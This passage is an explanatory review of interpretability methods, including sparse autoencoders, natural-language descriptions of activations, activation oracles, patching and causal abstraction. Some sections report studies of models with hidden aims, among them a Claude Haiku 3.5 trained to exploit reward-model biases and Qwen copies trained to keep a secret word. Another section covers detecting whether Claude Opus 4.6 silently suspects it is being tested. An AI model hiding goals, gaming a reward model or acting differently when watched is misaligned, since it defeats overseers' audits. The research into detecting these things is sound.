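Random networks may also *create* sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network: sums of a few known features, and plain noise with the same mean and spread. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could represent the feature data with far fewer active latents than the noise. After it passed through, the difference was much smaller. So if an SAE finds a sparse code for a layer, that is poor evidence that the layer's input was sparse. The experiments do not show which explanation matters more in Pythia.

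In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results differ because rare items in language are often the meaningful ones, while a chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, a trained network is least likely to outperform a random one in this comparison when individual input tokens are already meaningful.

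### Separating single-word latents from broader ones

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simple latents, such as ones that respond to a single word. To check, they took the texts that activated each latent most and calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, pₜ. The latent's *token entropy* is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

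In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But entropy can't serve as a measure of meaning by itself, because it was also high in the noise control, where no token had a consistent vector. Only together do the two measures tell the networks apart:

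| Network | Description score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | Near chance | High |

Several interpretability researchers replied that the scoring procedure explains much of the original result. A latent that responds to one token is the easiest kind to describe, and a scoring model can apply the description "active on the word *file*" almost without error. A random network with many such latents can therefore get a high average score. Bricken and colleagues had also tested a one-layer network with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token latents, but the others were hard to interpret, and the automated scores did distinguish the random network from the trained one.

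This reply is compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusion that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned features. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. The reply also suggests a better test, in which researchers could first predict each latent's activity from the current token alone, using a lookup table, and then report how much the description improves that prediction. The lookup table would serve the same purpose as a surface baseline for a probe, and single-token latents would no longer raise the average.

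### Recovering features that are known in advance

Training an SAE on a random network shows what it finds without learned content, but not whether the latents it finds in a trained network are the right ones, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from features they chose themselves, 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They trained four current SAE designs on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

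When every feature was equally common, three of the designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true directions. With BatchTopK, one of these three, only 3 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is expected because a rare feature contributes almost nothing to the average error, so giving it a latent during training barely reduces that error.

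The task was hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, reading one feature along its own direction typically picks up interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45 times a feature's strength. But TopK recovered the equally common features almost perfectly, so they were recoverable. The other designs could have reconstructed the activations with the true directions, but they used different ones. This is a clear case of non-identifiability, so accurate reconstruction does not establish that the latents are the features that produced the data.

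### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B. They kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the network. With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder is trained. With a *frozen encoder*, the random weights that determine which texts activate each latent stay fixed, while the threshold and the decoder are trained. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

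They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. In the probing test, they picked the latent whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and fitted a probe to that latent alone. In the editing test, they replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

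The paper's headline results are close. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. However, these figures take the best baseline for each test. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 show that no single baseline did well on everything:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
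| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama-3-8B and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for editing, so that test could hardly have shown a difference between good and bad latents.

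The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the best scores for interpretability and editing, is not really a random baseline. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any latent's starting direction. This rules out close alignment with the feature, but training can still turn a latent a long way towards it and can adjust the encoder freely.

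A stricter limit, with a required similarity of 0.95, provides better evidence. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The directions can therefore stay almost fixed with little loss on the probing and editing tests. In another result, one SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

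The frozen encoder is closer to a true null, because a random direction determines which texts activate each latent. About 30% of its latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Their descriptions may be accurate, because a trained network tends to give similar activations to texts with similar meanings, and the texts furthest along a random direction may well share a theme. But that theme would reflect the activation space as a whole, not a feature the SAE had learned.

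TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. An SAE method that succeeds on artificial data may therefore not succeed on a language model. The frozen baselines take little compute to run, and an SAE that clearly beat all of them would be better evidence than a high score alone.

### Do the latents help with other tasks?

If latents correspond to the concepts in a model, they should help researchers detect those concepts. Latents cannot add information to the activation, but they could make a probe easier to train, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

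Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in four difficult settings: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. These probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations in a dataset, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

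This is evidence against SAEs having a practical advantage in probing. It is weaker evidence about whether their latents are real features, because an ordinary probe can already combine all the units in a layer and so may detect a concept without a separate latent for it.

The benchmarks are another source of uncertainty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. The audit measured how much scores change when researchers repeat a test on the same SAE with a new random seed, whether scores track the truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they separate different stages of training. Chanin recommends abandoning two tests that failed more than one of these checks, including one meant to measure the removal of spurious correlations. The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. A version of the probing test was the most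 reliable, but even that version separated variants of one SAE design poorly.

Noise makes a near-tie between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline harder to interpret. In the probing results at layer 12, for example, the trained SAE led the frozen decoder by 0.029, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three runs. The test could easily miss a real difference of this size, so the near-tie shows that the test cannot validate the trained SAE, but it does not show that the two are equally good.

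### Describing activations in plain text

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations directly, without a fixed set of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study, called the describer and the reconstructor here. The describer receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then reconstructs the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

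This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train the describer to imitate summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the original passages. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

*Activation oracles* are a related tool that lets a researcher ask questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Asking questions is convenient, but the oracle's answer can be a guess based on the question rather than on the activation.

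### Does the description come from the activation?

A description can be correct for reasons that have little to do with the activation. The wording of a question may suggest the answer, or the describer may fill in details that usually go with a topic. The describer may also report something that is obvious from the passage, in which case a researcher could have learned as much by reading it. Different controls address these possibilities:

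| Control | Result that points to guessing or to the text alone |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question about an activation from an unrelated text | The answer stays the same |
| Give another model the passage without any activations | It answers just as well |
| Hide the property from both the passage and the question | The correct answers disappear |
| Change the model's internal state but leave the prompt alone | The description stays the same |

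The comparison with a model that reads only the passage matters most for claims about hidden thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their describers on tasks with known answers, and scores generally rose with training. On one classification task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. But they note that a language model given the full passage would probably do well on all these tasks. The scores are therefore useful for comparing describers, but they don't show that describers reveal anything beyond the text.

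Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated, made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. A describer that receives no question can't be influenced by its wording, but it can still guess. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a mention of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of royal annals that fits the topic but did not appear in the text.

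Such errors are common. In the describer for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of claims about people and other entities and 24% of claims about details were. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But recurrence is only moderate evidence that a claim is true, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and may lead to the same mistake.

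### False descriptions that still reconstruct the activation

If false claims made the reconstruction worse, training could remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and found that removing a true one harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the idea more directly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one describer in the normal way. For another, they asked Claude to write false descriptions for the initial stage, then continued with the same training. The judge was again Claude, which split each description into claims and compared them with the passage:

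| Initial descriptions | Explained variance at the end | Correct claims before further training | Correct claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The describer that started with false descriptions still made almost only false claims, yet it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the normal describer. Further training also made the normal describer less accurate. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a description is true.

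One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last token correctly. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which covers the last token, explained variance still reached 0.67. Much of the score may therefore depend on identifying one token, just as single-token latents can raise an SAE's average score. The false claims may also have been related to the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

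Training removed content that was useless for reconstruction. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, and it disappeared within the first 12% of the further training. Because the sentence was always the same, it carried no information about the activation, and it took up space in a description of limited length.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training data, and even the normal describer was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the Opus describer had a lower explained variance, 0.61, which is a further sign that higher explained variance does not always mean more accurate descriptions.

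### Reading a word that the text does not contain

Researchers can plant information in the model's weights to rule out guessing from the text. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". They recorded each copy's activations while it wrote a response, then asked an oracle to name the word. In some tests the copy gave hints about the word, so the response might have revealed it. In others it wrote uninformative text or answered an unrelated request.

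An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact secret word 94% of the time in copies trained only to play the secret-word game, giving hints but never the word itself. This is an average over five kinds of response, so the oracle must have succeeded at least 70% of the time on even the hardest kind. Neither the question nor an unrelated response contained the word, so this is good evidence that the oracle read it from the activations. The oracle did worse on copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

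Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping copies, which might be expected to make them specialists:

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracles had become worst at reading the secret word that was present throughout their own training. A probe on such an oracle's internal activations could still predict that word far better than chance. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in a group of middle layers, the word became more likely in its answers again. The information had therefore reached the oracle but not its output, so an oracle's failure to mention something is not evidence that the activation lacks it.

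The separate probes on the secret-keeping copies are harder to interpret. They identified the word almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, a probe could have learned to recognise each copy by some other trace of its training. Putting all of a copy's activations in either the training or the test data would distinguish between the two explanations.

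### Beliefs that nobody can check

Developers would most like to use text descriptions to detect things that a model does not say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed someone was testing it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to a test.

Checking 50 descriptions per conversation makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count as aware. The researchers therefore applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions. Two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, more than 5% of the conversations counted as aware, including seven sets in which the model never said that it suspected a test.

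Tests differ from ordinary use in format as well as purpose, so format could confound this comparison. Some of the descriptions only identified a well-known benchmark by its format. Two further experiments help address this possible confound. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, while keeping the task, lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven sets, although several differences were within the noise. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting that direction lowered it.

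These results support the claim that the descriptions reflect something in the activations related to being tested. They do not fully distinguish a belief that the model is being tested from recognition of a benchmark's style, because realistic prompts also look less like a benchmark. The direction came from prompts that announced a test, and Noël found that such directions depend heavily on how the prompts are written. The rates also can't be used as probabilities, because in a scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared more often in the model's output than in the descriptions.

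Researchers can also edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. This result is better evidence than a convincing description, because the edit didn't add an instruction to choose odd numbers.

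### When the describer already knows the answer

The describer starts as a copy of the model under study, so its descriptions may also reflect knowledge it inherited from that model, not just what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose developers had deliberately given it the hidden aim of exploiting the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study. The describer's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study by name, although its own training data contained none of these documents.

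The name may have come from the activation, but the describer had inherited the same knowledge in its weights, so it might have needed only a slight hint of "reward" in the activation to supply the rest. Describers trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which is one reason to think that the activation mattered. A stronger control would start the describer from the original Haiku 3.5, which had never seen the documents, or show that model's activations to the existing describer.

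Knowing the source of the clue is essential for a claim about what the model was thinking at a particular token, but it matters less to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden aim. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify the aim without seeing any of the model's training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help.

### How far developers trust these tools

In December 2026, Lindsey described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from seeking a full account of neural networks to work that could improve safety within months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic,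 plan to use text descriptions in audits of future models, to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. But they advise reading the descriptions for their themes and being sceptical of individual factual claims.

Such tools are more reliable when they suggest a hypothesis that researchers can check in another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, and references to other foreign languages stayed rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

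## Intervening on an activation to see whether the model uses it

Even when a probe or text description accurately identifies information in an activation, the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers also change the activation partway through the computation and observe the output.

### Removing, steering and patching

Suppose a researcher has found a direction v, scaled to length one. An activation h has the score s = v · h along it. Three common interventions change this score and leave everything perpendicular to v as it was:

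- *Removal*, or ablation, sets the score to zero: h′ = h − sv.
- *Steering* adds a fixed amount α of the direction, whatever the score was: h′ = h + αv.
- *Patching* swaps in the score t that another input has at the same place in the network: h′ = h + (t − s)v.

The rest of the network then runs on h′. For example, if h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 4. Removal gives (1.6, −1.2), steering with α = 3 gives (5.8, 4.4), and patching from an input with a score of −1 gives (1, −2).

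Researchers can also patch a whole activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

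Each intervention supports a different claim:

| Intervention | What a change in the output suggests | Why the output might not change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The output depends on this part of the activation | The model does not use it, or another part of the network makes up for the loss |
| Steering | Later layers respond to this direction | Later layers ignore it, or the push was too small |
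| Patching | The difference between the two inputs along this direction is enough to change the answer | The relevant difference lies elsewhere, or the network holds a second copy |

Removal can also push an activation far outside its normal range. If false statements score around 40 and true ones around 60, removal sets both to zero, a score unlike anything later layers received in training. Setting every score to the average of 50 also erases the distinction but disturbs the activation much less.

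### Why the comparison needs a random direction of equal size

Any large change to an activation can alter the output, whether or not the direction means anything. Repeating the intervention with random directions shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

The random change has to be as large as the real one. For steering, this only requires using the same α. Removing a random direction usually changes an activation too little, because the activation's score along that direction is very small. Suppose an activation has 4,096 units, a length of 50 and a score of 10 along the supposed truth direction. Its score along a random direction will typically be about 50/√4096, or 0.8, so a fair comparison subtracts 10 times the random direction instead. For patching, the random change should have length |t − s|.

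Comparing against one random direction is not enough, because some random directions will have a large effect by chance. With many, the researcher can calculate a p-value the same way as with shuffled labels. Sahoo and colleagues did this in their steering experiment.

Random directions are a fairly weak comparison because a trained network's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and later layers may respond more strongly to changes along those directions. Intervening at the same strength along directions for unrelated properties, such as text length or sentiment, is a stricter comparison.

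### From probing to intervention

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed the limits of probing by training probes that decoded a linguistic property the task did not need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network can inherit such a property from its embeddings. Also in 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues published *amnesic probing*, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Later studies have applied this idea to much smaller parts of a model's computation.

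Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features produce a probe's score. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the output of the small neural network in each layer as a sum of a few features. For each prompt, they identified the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the model's next token. They then removed the features that contributed only to the score, only to the token, or to both.

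These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept:

| Concept | Probe score before | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without shared features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 36.5 | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −11.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 2.9 | 67% |

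Removing the token-only features had the opposite effect. It changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases but left the probe scores almost unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits that represent a concept are separate from those that produce the output.

The results show that a researcher can greatly reduce a probe's score without changing the next token. They are weaker evidence for separate circuits, because the method had already classified the probe-only features as unimportant for the next token. Unsurprisingly, removing those features rarely changed it. For three of the four concepts, the probe score moved most when the researchers removed the *shared* features, and removing them also changed many tokens.

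The study did not compare these removals with removing the same number of random features. This matters especially for the token-only result, which for toxicity involved removing about 350 features per prompt. The measure also counts only changes in the most likely next token, so it would miss any effect a concept had only on the probabilities of other tokens or on the text several sentences later.

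In Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features changed no tokens for any concept. For truthfulness, though, the probe score did not change either. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 probe-only features, so there was little to remove.

### Does steering show that the model uses a direction?

People often argue that steering shows sufficiency but not necessity, because a strong enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

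A very small network from Makelov and colleagues shows that steering an activation can change a model's output even when the model doesn't normally use that activation. The network receives a number x, computes three hidden units h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2. But h₂ is zero for every input, so it carries no information, and removing it doesn't change the output.

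One researcher tested the argument on refusal and sycophancy in several open models. Some directions could be used to detect and steer a behaviour, but removing them did not reduce it. In a Gemma-2 model, removing the direction between the class averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing an adjusted version of that direction lowered it by 17.

The researcher's explanation is that the class-average difference was mostly a confound, so removing it left the direction the model uses largely intact. This can't be the full explanation, because removing that difference makes the two groups' averages equal along every direction, including the one the model uses. The behaviour may have survived because later layers rebuilt the signal, or because a direction fitted at one token did not work at other tokens.

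The evidence has other weaknesses. The researcher reports no comparison with random directions, and used the same 22 tests to choose and evaluate the rule for deciding between the two versions of a direction. One of the directions that failed the removal test had an AUROC of 0.49, so it had not detected the behaviour to begin with. The argument doesn't depend on these experiments and is a good reason to combine steering with removal, although removal can miss things too.

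### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The output is Y = A or B, which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1, so Y always equals X.

If a researcher sets unit A to 0, unit B still carries the input and the output stays correct. The output also stays correct if the researcher sets only B to 0, because A still carries the input. Taken separately, these tests suggest that the network needs neither unit.

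Researchers often look instead for a *circuit*, a set of units that reproduces the behaviour when they remove everything else. Here, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves an arbitrary choice between A and B, since they play identical roles.

Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 separates the explanations:

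| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of "only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only "both matter" is right in every column. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is the same as patching in A from a run with X = 1, so patching can reveal an effect that removal misses. But patching A from a run with X = 0 into a run with X = 1 changes nothing, because B is still 1. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions.

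Large networks also contain redundant pathways, and later components sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one (the hydra effect). Adding interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in the example we know which interventions to try, whereas in a language model the backup pathways may be active only in some contexts. Until someone finds an intervention that separates the candidates, we can conclude that either pathway is enough, but not that one of them is *the* mechanism.

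### How patching can create an effect

Patching along a direction can also make the model appear to use information that it doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with their three-unit network.

Suppose we patch activations from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden units are (5, 0, 5) for the first input and (1, 0, 1) for the second. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, because h₃ carries the input to the output.

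We next patch along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. The two inputs have scores of 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v, or (2, 2, 0), and the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

This direction combines two units: h₁, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂, which can affect the output but is always zero. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1. When we patch them together, the variation in h₁ determines how far the patch pushes h₂, which creates a pathway from input to output that the network never uses on its own.

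Each layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, contains a small neural network that has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore cannot affect the output. A search for directions that change the answer can easily combine one of these dimensions with a direction that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the small neural network in layer 8 does not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to look for a direction in that network's activations that they could patch to make the model favour the wrong name. They also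 searched the main activation vector after layer 8, to which every component adds its output.

They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means the model then preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Small network in layer 8 | Main activation vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
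| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the small network, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and patching all the hidden units slightly *increased* the preference for the correct name. In the main vector, patching the full direction, the direction without that part, and the whole vector gave similar results. The researchers tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, so the contrast is unlikely to come from memorised examples. They also found an effective direction in the layer's hidden units after replacing the small network's weights with random ones.

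The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that, when patched, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the layer's whole hidden activation had almost no effect. They argue that this explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that does not appear to store it.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

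*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and argues that even a direction the network uses can fail the test.

Wu and colleagues use h₃ in the three-unit network as their example. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1). The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part that affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the part that affects the output, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5. By this measure, h₃ looks like an illusion, even though it is the only unit that carries the signal.

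The calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the direction of that part, which requires a vector of length one. With that length, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the output is 5, and h₃ passes the test. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make it larger.

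Their broader point still holds, because the illusory direction now passes the test too. The network has only one output, so the direction's readable part lies on the same line, and the test cannot distinguish it from h₃. The distinction also depends partly on how this network is described. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units would turn the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a language model, where such a rotation would mix activations from different components.

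The researchers also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Patching the small network changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while patching the main vector changed it in 74.8%. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything and warn that a measure based on log-odds can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same.

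Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper. The correct name normally has odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would lower them to about 6.5 to 1. One component rarely changes the answer alone, but three with this effect could. This is a fair defence of the measure for components that share a task. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiment on facts, which searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only produce one particular answer.

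Both groups find information about the name's position in the main vector after layer 8 and hardly any in the small network. They disagree about whether the direction in the small network is a misleading result or a discovery about an unused pathway. This disagreement matters little for a claim about what the model uses in normal operation, because a pathway that becomes active only under the patch does not support that claim. Patching the whole component as well as the direction is an easy way to detect such a pathway.

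### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, an approach called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm for completing the sentence about Mary and John might compute one intermediate value, whether the giver is the first or second person named, and then output the other name.

To test this, researchers choose a reversible map φ that converts an activation into a new list of numbers. They let some of these numbers stand for the intermediate value, replace them with the corresponding numbers from another input, convert the list back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. They then compare the output with what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs match. If φ is a rotation, this is the same as patching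 along one or more directions. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation to maximize this accuracy.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
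- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible map can succeed by doing the algorithm's work itself, even if the network never computes the intermediate value. Because every input has its own activation, φ can in effect identify the input and look up the intermediate value. If a swap creates a list of numbers that no real input produces, the reverse map can send that list to any unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

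The conditions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. They note that some networks cannot produce every output, though in practice language models seem able to.

Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot solve the task. They used reversible neural networks as maps to align Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm of the kind described above. They achieved perfect alignment for randomly weighted models of every size, and could also align the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Rotations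 came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model.

The choice of map also affects claims about where a network computes something. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions is not enough to show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

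### The case for restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues' result resembles the problem with powerful probes, and the remedy is similar. Restricting φ to rotations limits how much of the algorithm the map can carry out. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, researchers have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map, and they have no agreed way to do so.

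The evidence for linear storage in language models is good but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* stated in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly, and a search limited to rotations would find few such variables in larger models even if they were common.

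Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. It had therefore learned something specific to the training names rather than a general way to read their order. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

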